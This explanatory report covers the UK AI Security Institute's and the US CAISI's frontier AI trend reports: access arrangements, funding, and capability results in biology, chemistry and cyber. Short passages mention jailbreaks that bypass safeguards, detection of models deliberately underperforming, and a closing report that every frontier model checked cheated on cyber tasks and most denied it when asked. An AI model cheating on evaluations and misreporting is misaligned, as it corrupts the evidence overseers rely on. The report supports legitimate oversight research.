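# Frontier AI trend reports from national AI security institutes

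## The institutes and what they publish

In a frontier AI trend report, a government body publishes its own test results on many advanced AI models, arranged by date to show how the models' abilities change over time. The two best-known publishers are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, drew on two years of testing. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and has published assessments comparing Chinese and American models.

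The Trends Report reports, for example, that the best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person an hour or more rose from below 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. To measure a change like this, the same tester has to give successive models comparable tasks and keep the scores.

### Terms, and some similar documents

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 may be far behind it two years later.

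An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or of how well its protections hold. Some evaluations are exams. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology, and compares the models' scores with those of human specialists. Others are practical exercises, such as one in which the model has to work its way through a simulated computer network as an intruder would.

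In exercises like these, testers run the model as an *agent*, a system that carries out many steps on a user's behalf. A language model by itself only produces text, so testers add a *scaffold*, software that lets it run commands, search the web or split a job into parts. The test therefore measures the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold can raise the score without any change to the model.

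*Safeguards* are measures a developer uses to try to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or running a second system that monitors the conversation and blocks harmful answers. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are available for anyone to download and run. (AISI's glossary reserves "open-source" for models whose code and training data are also freely available.) An institute can test such a model without asking the developer for anything, but anyone who downloads it can also strip out the safeguards.

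Several other kinds of document are easy to confuse with a trend report. A government test of one model provides only one data point, so it can't show a trend. A developer's safety document, usually called a "system card" or "model card", covers one release or a few, and the company decides what goes into it. It may still include government findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article from a news site on AI policy, notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

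Reviews of other people's research, such as the International AI Safety Report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cover more ground than any one institute's laboratory work. AISI cautions that its Trends Report is not a comprehensive literature review, and most of the report's figures come from the institute's own tests. But the estimate of how far open models trail closed ones uses data from two outside groups, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and the non-profit METR.

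### The British institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. By the end of that year it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot order a company to fix or withhold a model.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the AI Security Institute (AISI) shares findings day to day with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. Personal ties also give it influence. According to Transformer, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director.

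### The American center and its three names

MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, traces the American body to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which some American writers shorten to "AISI", so it can be confused with the British institute. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and spoke of freeing innovators from regulation that he said had used national security as a pretext. But the center stayed inside NIST, and two people familiar with it told Transformer that it kept testing frontier models as it had under Biden.

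The center almost certainly took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), between 29 September and 12 October 2026. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The US Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, a web page on the order, states that the department is changing its wording as directed. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, was last edited on 30 September 2026. The center's new name had appeared in the press by 12 October, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

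The center still studies AI under its new name. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the order applies the term to whatever US law already defines as AI. "Superintelligence" usually means a machine far beyond human ability, but the center's name does not imply that the systems it tests are that capable. Its published model assessments carry the earlier name, CAISI.

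The center's leadership also changed several times that year. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. Chris Fall led the center after him. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, says that Burns's replacement resigned within months and that the head of NIST has also been acting director since.

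Control of the center was also shifting. Reuters, citing The Information, describes a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics of the arrangement, which is only weeks old, told the Associated Press they feared that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

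### Budgets and staff

CAISI could use more money. Published figures differ on the gap between its budget and that of Britain's AISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer puts it at about $15 million and says AISI has almost six times as much.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as CAISI's income. Congress appropriated $10 million. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pot for upgrading government technology, spread over two years. Half the loan plus the appropriation makes $15 million for the year. The implied British figure barely moves:

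- eight times $10 million is $80 million;
- six times $15 million is $90 million, and "almost" six times is somewhat less.

By both accounts, AISI's funding is roughly $80–90 million a year. The lower American figure better reflects what CAISI can count on, because the loan is temporary.

Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. It also reports that CAISI has a reputation for some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. Staff size still matters for a trend series, because every new model needs testing and older models may need retesting when the tasks change.

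Congress has considered closing part of the gap. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most House budget rules allowed at the time, and would write the center's duties into law for the first time. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, which is more than AISI has. Until Congress passes such a law, the administration sets the center's tasks and can change them.

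### Two mandates and two kinds of series

AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. The UK government says the Trends Report is meant to counter hype and misinformation about what AI systems can do, and to provide evidence that ministries, companies and researchers can share.

CAISI's list of tasks is longer and more pointed. In the version MeriTalk printed in June 2025, the center was to be industry's main government contact for testing, help write voluntary standards, and make voluntary agreements with developers. It was to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the spread of foreign AI, look for backdoors in it, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American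 technology abroad. The current list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly identical, with "SI" in place of "AI".

CAISI's June 2025 list of tasks included comparing foreign models with American ones but did not mention publishing the results. The instruction to publish came with the White House's AI Action Plan, which the US Department of Commerce dates to 23 July 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directs the center to research frontier models from the People's Republic of China and publish evaluations of them.

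That evaluation, released on 30 September 2025, was an early result of the instruction. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones (three from OpenAI, one from Anthropic) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. It named every model. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the widest gap in software engineering and cyber tasks. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In his statement on the release, Lutnick took the results as proof that "American AI dominates". The evaluation also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which fits less easily with his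 claim.

The Trends Report does not identify models or companies. AISI says its aim is to show high-level trends, not to compare particular developers. Its typical chart is a step line showing the best score so far, which rises whenever a model beats the record. Readers learn that models passed 40% on hour-long software tasks, but not whose model did it or how many companies had reached that level.

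The institutes' choice of subjects also follows their mandates. AISI's report covers cyber skills, chemistry and biology, the ability to work autonomously, possible loss of human control, safeguards, and effects on society such as emotional dependence on chatbots. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also covers performance and security, but it adds subjects that concern DeepSeek as a commercial and political rival, including what the models cost to use, how widely people have adopted them, and how often they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's inaccurate or misleading narratives.

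Anonymity makes it hard for outsiders to check a British curve against other tests of the same models. The American results name the models, so outsiders can check them, at least on the public benchmarks, but the publishing instruction as NIST describes it covers only Chinese models. American models serve as the baseline, and readers will learn little about how dangerous those models have themselves become from a comparison in which they are expected to do better.

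The Trends Report plots its curves in one document, whereas each CAISI evaluation covers one developer's models on one date. An evaluation contributes to a trend only once later assessments put more models on the same scale. One later assessment covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI stopped publishing these assessments in 2026 but still issues guidance on method. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI.

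### Other countries

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, France and India have each set up or announced a public body for AI safety or security. (Canada's, like the American center, is abbreviated CAISI.) Several have taken part in joint testing exercises with AISI and the American center, but these try out methods on a few models at a single point in time, so they don't show trends. None of the seven has a well-known series comparable to the British or American one, with its own results on many frontier models arranged by date. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on the lack of a prominent example rather than a systematic search of each institute's publications, and a series in Japanese or Korean could easily go unnoticed in English-language discussion.

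## How the institutes get models to test

An institute's access to a model can range from sending questions to the same service that customers use to retraining the model. Retraining helps the institute find out what someone else could turn the model into. Between these extremes, access mostly depends on what the developer will allow, although an institute can simply download an open-weight model.

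### Testing without special permission

Most companies sell access to their models through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. An institute that uses the ordinary API tests what the public gets, with every filter working, so this is the right way to measure how well a product resists misuse. A developer could close the institute's account, but it would be refusing a government something it sells to almost everyone else.

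CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) ran its safeguard and security tests on the public configuration of the American models (Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5), with the filters that ordinary users face. One test gave models ten tasks in writing code that exploits a software flaw. It counted how many messages, out of a possible 300, a model completed before it or its filters refused to continue, which GLM-5.2 never did.

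For GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models, CAISI instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. Neither company could refuse access, watch the tests or withdraw the model halfway through. Having the weights also lets testers examine a model's internal activity, which an ordinary API doesn't expose. AISI has trained small classifiers to recognise from this activity when a model is deliberately underperforming.

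The drawback is that the institute has to set the model up itself, and a mistake in the setup can look like a weakness in the model. CAISI took several precautions:

- It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its own users.
- It reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to check for errors.
- On mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, without which scores were 5–10% lower.

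CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own API might give different results, especially on safeguards. Its safeguard comparison is therefore between American products, including their filters, and a Chinese model run on a user's own machines. This is a fair way to measure how easily a malicious user could get help from each, but it can't show whether Z.ai builds worse filters than Anthropic.

The download route also works only after release, and only for as long as developers keep publishing weights.

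### Access that only the developer can give

**Early versions.** Testing a model before release can reveal problems while the developer still has time to fix them. The developer decides whether to share the model, how early, and which version. The UK AI Security Institute says companies give it API access, sometimes before release, to "checkpoints", which are versions of a model saved at different stages. In an early example, Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the institute before launching it in June 2024, according to MeriTalk.

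The Trends Report doesn't mark which of its results came from early versions. It plots each model at its first release date, regardless of when AISI tested it. For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later checkpoint but still plotted it at the original date. AISI acknowledges that if the later version was better, the original model looks stronger than it was and progress since then looks slower.

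The institutes get some models with certain protections turned off. A model's trained refusals are *model-level* safeguards, while separate software that blocks dangerous answers is a *system-level* safeguard. With closed models, only the developer can turn that software off for a tester.

For the capability tests in the July 2026 assessment, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the system-level safeguards disabled. CAISI wanted to measure the most a model could do, and a blocked request would have counted as a failure. It left the trained-in refusals in place in every model, including GLM-5.2, whose refusals it could have removed. Blocked requests could have greatly affected the results of cyber tests. On ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on the software engine inside the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available points, GPT-5.5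 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. If filters had blocked some of the American models' work, their measured lead over GLM-5.2 would have been smaller.

Mythos Preview had the top score on five of the nine capability benchmarks, but CAISI doesn't list it among the models for the safeguard tests and doesn't explain why.

AISI also receives some models with different safeguards from those on the public version. It found that its best jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) extract forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. AISI does not specify where the model without safeguards came from.

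*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on new examples. It lets testers find out what an attacker could do with stolen weights or with the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. AISI often has no access to these services for closed models, which is one reason it gives for why its scores may be too low.

AISI's research on political persuasion shows how closed models limit what it can test. It gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, so that it could measure the effect of size alone. It then trained some of them specifically to persuade, and found that small models could rival much larger ones. AISI could do neither with closed models, and had to accept whatever training the companies had given them. Where the companies kept the scale of that training secret, it used estimates from Epoch AI, a research group. AISI found that persuasiveness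 rose with scale in both open and closed models.

### The agreements

The American agreements began on 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic set up a framework for access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

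On 5 May 2026 CAISI also signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. Developers "frequently" gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies can take part. They are also meant to support "voluntary product improvements", which leaves any fix to the company.

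The government renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

The Commerce Department's page about the new agreements disappeared within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reports that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. Rozen reports nothing to suggest that the agreements were cancelled or that the testing stopped.

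Britain's agreement with Google DeepMind is easier to examine because the government published the text. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), dated 11 December 2025, came out a week before the Trends Report. The agreement is voluntary, not legally binding, and runs for 36 months. Most of it concerns public services and science. On testing, Google DeepMind agrees to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on subjects such as signs of accelerating AI progress.

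A separate research agreement started the same day. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it includes sharing the company's proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI and publishing joint reports. The UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists the first research subjects, including AI's effect on the economy and ways to monitor a model's written reasoning.

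Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both institutes on testing the company's frontier models and safeguards.

These public documents leave out much of what a reader of trend reports would want to know:

- **Timing.** The American announcements promise access before release but give no number of days. "Priority" access in the British memorandum doesn't necessarily mean access before release.
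- **Confidentiality.** The British text requires both sides to follow data protection law but has no terms for trade secrets or test results. The American announcements mention classified testing without explaining what a company can ask CAISI to keep secret.
- **Publication.** None of the documents gives an institute the right to publish its results over a company's objection, and none gives a company a veto. The joint publications promised by Google DeepMind belong to the research partnership.

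Other contracts may settle these points. The British memorandum allows separate binding agreements, and the full American memoranda do not appear to be public.

The testers also need to keep their questions secret. When a company runs the model, it may be able to see the questions, and a test loses its value if a model is trained on the answers. CAISI is working on this with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. NIST's *Announcement* of their agreement describes joint research on ways to evaluate models while protecting private information.

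### The unpublished American framework

In August 2026 the White House finished a second voluntary arrangement, this one under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order calls for participating developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before they go to "trusted partners", the first outside organisations to receive them. Models qualify based on a classified test of their cyber ability.

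The White House met AI companies on 4 August to go through the framework but did not publish it. Most of what is known about its contents comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would review the model. During the review, developers would keep it in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that the framework was expected to set rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure, which earlier announcements had left open.

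Officials reportedly encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible. A late version is more like the released product, so the test results should apply better to that product. But late testing gives the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find, and more reason to resist a delay.

The framework leaves out open models, which seems an odd choice for a review before release. A company can patch or withdraw a closed model after launch, but it can't do either to copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models. The government can still test an open model after release, but by then everyone else has access to it too.

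On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for disclosure of the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor reported on a letter from more than two dozen organisations on the left and right asking for its release. Later that month the administration reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents.

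Another objection, raised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the test standards and decides which models meet them. The paper proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors, since they don't depend on AI companies for money. This would take more time and money, though many of those centers already have the staff and secure facilities.

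CAISI's place in the new process is uncertain, though Transformer mentions reports that it would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. The framework may still add little to any public trend series, because the central test is classified.

### Refusals and late access

Critics of voluntary testing worry that a company can refuse access, delay it, or cooperate less after an embarrassing result. Companies have done at least the first two. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet let the British institute test their newest models before release. Time reported in August 2025 that Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public launch. The Trends Report describes early access as happening "in some cases".

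It is not known how common this is. Neither the Trends Report nor CAISI's July 2026 assessment lists the models that the institute asked for but didn't get, or the number of days it had with each model it tested. AISI's lack of fine-tuning access could mean that companies refused, that they don't offer fine-tuning for the model, or that AISI never asked.

A company's refusal to allow testing before release has a limited effect on a chart of the best score so far, because the institute can test the model through the public API once it is on sale and add the score then. Losing access to the model with its filters off is more serious, because a filtered model may score below its real ability. A model that the company uses internally and never releases won't appear on the chart unless the company offers it for testing. Because this access depends on companies' consent, capability curves should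 mostly show progress late and understate it.

Needing companies' consent could also discourage the institutes from criticizing them, though the evidence on this is harder to interpret. AISI reported finding jailbreaks that worked across a range of malicious requests in every system it tested, but it named no companies, so none of them had much to lose. CAISI names models, and its harshest findings concern Chinese developers, whose permission it didn't need. That pattern would appear if CAISI were holding back to keep American companies' goodwill, but it could also result from CAISI's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so it doesn't show that companies influenced the results.

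### What companies do after a finding

Companies sometimes act on the institutes' findings. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described specific security improvements that resulted from testing by CAISI and AISI. These posts are good evidence because the companies themselves connected the changes to the tests, but they are also examples that both the companies and the government were happy to publicise.

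The broadest count so far, in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), is much less encouraging. The study examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and other testing organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. It extracted 1,120 findings and narrowed these to 211 adverse results about identifiable models or developers that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

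That leaves 25 findings with a response that met the standard. The true number of fixes is probably higher, because a company that quietly repaired a flaw, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the tester, would count as not having responded. The study covers many kinds of tester, so 86% is not a failure rate for AISI or CAISI, which may get more attention from developers than an academic group does. A finding about an unnamed model generally can't be counted, so the public can learn little from the Trends Report's anonymous results about whether companies acted on them.

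The Trends Report shows some companies' safeguards getting stronger. AISI needed 10 minutes to break one system's defences against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later. The report links this progress to new layers of protection that several companies had added. They may have added them because of testing, their own research or fear of a scandal, and the published results don't show which of these reasons mattered.

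### Consent or a legal duty

One argument for voluntary access is that companies have already shared a lot under it. Developers have given CAISI unreleased models and turned off filters for it. Google DeepMind has offered AISI ideas, data and joint work with its researchers. A law could require a company to supply a model, but it would be harder to make engineers explain how best to run it or disclose a weakness that the testers had missed. Companies that expected every finding to start an enforcement case might share only what the law required.

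This argument is reasonable, but it cannot be tested against the published agreements, which show only what companies did without a legal duty. American companies also were not entirely free to choose. Transformer reports that in 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI was only peripheral to those decisions, but a company that knows the government can block its product has a strong reason to cooperate with the government's testers.

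A law could also set a minimum and leave the rest voluntary. It might require companies to give access before release and answer each serious finding in writing, while research partnerships continued as they are. The Belfer Center study compares AI testing with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal rules for access, response and follow-up could make companies' reactions more consistent. The case for a minimum seems strong, because the cooperation that defenders of the voluntary approach value most is also the easiest for companies to withdraw. Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain is due to run until about December 2028, but it is non-binding, so the company could end AISI's access sooner.

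## What the UK report measures and what it found

AISI tested language models released between 2022 and October 2025, using access that companies gave it. The Trends Report tracks the models' abilities in chemistry and biology, hacking, and working without supervision. In each area, AISI tested successive models, usually giving each one ten attempts at each task, so the results form time series. The evidence on safeguards, persuasion and the public's use of AI comes mostly from single studies, which describe one moment even where AISI words the finding as a trend.

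AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and that the report contains only a selection of them. AISI says the tasks behind its headline charts are representative of the full collection, but outsiders can't check this because AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

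### Chemistry and biology

AISI's two private question sets work like written exams. They cover experiment design, laboratory technique, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. The people in the comparison group had PhDs in relevant subjects or similar professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. AISI designed the questions to be hard, and the group scored only 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry.

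Some of the questions deal with troubleshooting: an experiment has gone wrong, and the model has to work out why. A separate test adds pictures, such as a photograph of a dish of bacteria, and words the question as a beginner in the laboratory might. The UK AI Security Institute gives these expert scores and dates:

| Test | Expert score | First model to beat the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | early 2024 |
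| Chemistry questions | 48% | third quarter of 2024 |
| Troubleshooting questions | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | mid-2024 |
| Troubleshooting from images (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | second quarter of 2025, on two of the three |

AISI plots the models' scores relative to the experts' scores, which makes the results easy to misread. In biology, models went from 40% below the experts in 2022 to 60% above them in 2025. The experts scored 38%, so the models' scores rose from about 23% to about 61% of the available marks. On troubleshooting, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% above that, or a little over 80% of the marks.

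AISI uses a set of language models to grade the troubleshooting answers. This makes it practical to grade open-ended answers from dozens of models, but the graders might give higher marks to answers written in a model's style, which would exaggerate the models' lead over human experts. Such a bias would affect the trend over time less than the comparison with people, because the same kind of grader marks older and newer models. AISI says that checking the quality of its automatic graders is still a significant part of its work on methods.

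AISI cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in the laboratory, so it also asks models to write *protocols*, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. The procedures are "dual-use", meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful applications. The published results cover one procedure each in bacteriology, virology and chemistry.

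Two grading models score each protocol from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and could not work. The tested models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and by the time of the Trends Report they were outperforming PhD-level experts at the task. They also write a protocol in seconds, whereas an expert needs several hours.

AISI checked the scale by having some of the protocols tested in a laboratory. This is some of the best evidence in the chemistry and biology results, because it ties a grade from a language model to whether an experiment can work. But the report doesn't give the number of protocols tested or AISI's method for choosing them, so readers can't work out how often a passing grade would be wrong.

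Models did less well at designing *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. AISI gave the models web search and biology software. When it also supplied the database codes for the DNA sequences, the best models retrieved the right sequences every time, and they were getting better at finding sequences without the codes. But they struggled to complete a whole design, sometimes joining the pieces in the wrong order. AISI still expects AI help to shorten the work from weeks to days.

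#### What novices gain

All of these tests measure the model by itself. A government worried about misuse also needs to know how much the model helps an untrained person. AISI studied this by asking people without a scientific background to write a protocol for a virology procedure. For those who used frontier models, the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high as for a group that had only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the benefit is very unlikely to be due to chance.

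Having 4.7 times the odds doesn't make success 4.7 times as likely. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the effect on the success rate depends on where the internet group started:

- if 5% of the internet group succeeded, the same ratio would imply about 20% with AI;
- if 20% of the internet group succeeded, it would imply about 54% with AI.

The Trends Report gives the ratio but not either group's success rate, so the practical size of the effect is unclear. The study also covers only written protocols, and carrying one out takes equipment, materials and manual skill.

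AISI also has some evidence on that next step from internal studies, in which novices with access to a language model could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this is weak evidence that the model made the difference, because more determined people might both ask more questions and do better work. The report gives no success rates for these studies either. Both kinds of result describe a single point in time, so they can't show whether the help novices get is growing as fast as the exam scores.

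By late 2026, AISI had moved on to specialised biological software. Its blog lists a test, published on 26 October 2026, of whether leading coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools would offer less protection. The exam and protocol scores in the Trends Report cover only models released by October 2025. They are best read as a minimum for the models of late 2026, because the report charts the best score so far, which can't go down.

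### Cyber

AISI's cyber suite consists of self-contained exercises in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The exercises cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), attacks on websites, and cryptography. Grading is simpler than in biology, because a model either retrieves the flag or doesn't.

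AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, gives the make-up of the 70 tasks it uses to compare models across the years, out of a full suite of 96:

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
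| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

(The summary of the Trends Report instead describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than one year of experience. Its glossary has one to three years, as does the July 2026 post.)

These levels are a looser comparison with humans than the biology exam. AISI had specialists sit the exam and recorded their scores, but for cyber it reports no success rates for actual apprentices or experts. A model that completes 50% of apprentice-level tasks isn't necessarily half as good as an apprentice, who might fail some of them too.

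In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. They first averaged above 20% in the last quarter of 2024 and reached 50% in the third quarter of 2025. Most of the rise came within the final year of this period.

The expert-level result in the Trends Report rests on much less evidence. A model first completed an expert-level task in the second quarter of 2025. AISI's summary compares this with the 2023 result and describes models as moving from apprentice level to expert level in two years. But both results reflect only occasional successes. In 2023, the models failed more than nine in ten apprentice-level tasks. The rise from 9% to 50% on apprentice-level tasks is a better guide to the pace of progress because it tracks a single level of difficulty.

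#### Attacks with many steps

Real attacks require many actions in a row, and a model that can complete one step may still fail at the whole sequence. To test this, AISI uses *cyber ranges*, networks of computers set up to resemble a target. The Trends Report gives results for the first three of nine flags in one range. Models were increasingly able to get the first, which AISI rates as a non-expert task. They rarely got the second or third, which AISI rates at apprentice level. On self-contained tasks at that level, models were completing half. AISI scored each flag separately, so these rates don't measure a full attack from beginning to end.

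This part of the cyber results went out of date fastest. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution of "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

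Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on a computer system that runs industrial equipment. A few weeks later, a newer checkpoint of the same model completed it in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

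By July, the best American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Four publicly released closed models had solved the exercise, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was due for open-weight release within days, averaged 17 steps but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That one success may matter more to network defenders than the average, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

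Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. They have no defenders trying to stop the attack, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. They also contain a deliberate route to the goal, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but that the test could not establish whether it would get through good defences. AISI plans to add active defences to the ranges, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

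#### The self-contained tasks in 2026

The self-contained tasks are reaching the same limit. Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level tasks in April 2026, a year after a model first completed one. The comparison with 2025 isn't exact, because AISI let models use up to 50 million *tokens* (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on each attempt, while it capped many earlier tests at 2.5 million. The higher cap doesn't explain the whole change, though. In May, AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt within the 2.5 million cap. AISI estimates that each of these tasks would take a human expert more than eight hours.

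The comparison set also has only eight expert tasks, so reliably completing one more would raise a model's average by 12.5 percentage points. The rise from no successes to 73% is far too large to be noise of this kind, but a single task could account for a ten-point gap between two recent models.

Some of the 2026 successes may also be the result of cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five frontier models AISI checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. A flag obtained by cheating is poor evidence of the skill the task is meant to measure, so the latest scores may be too high unless testers find and remove such cases.

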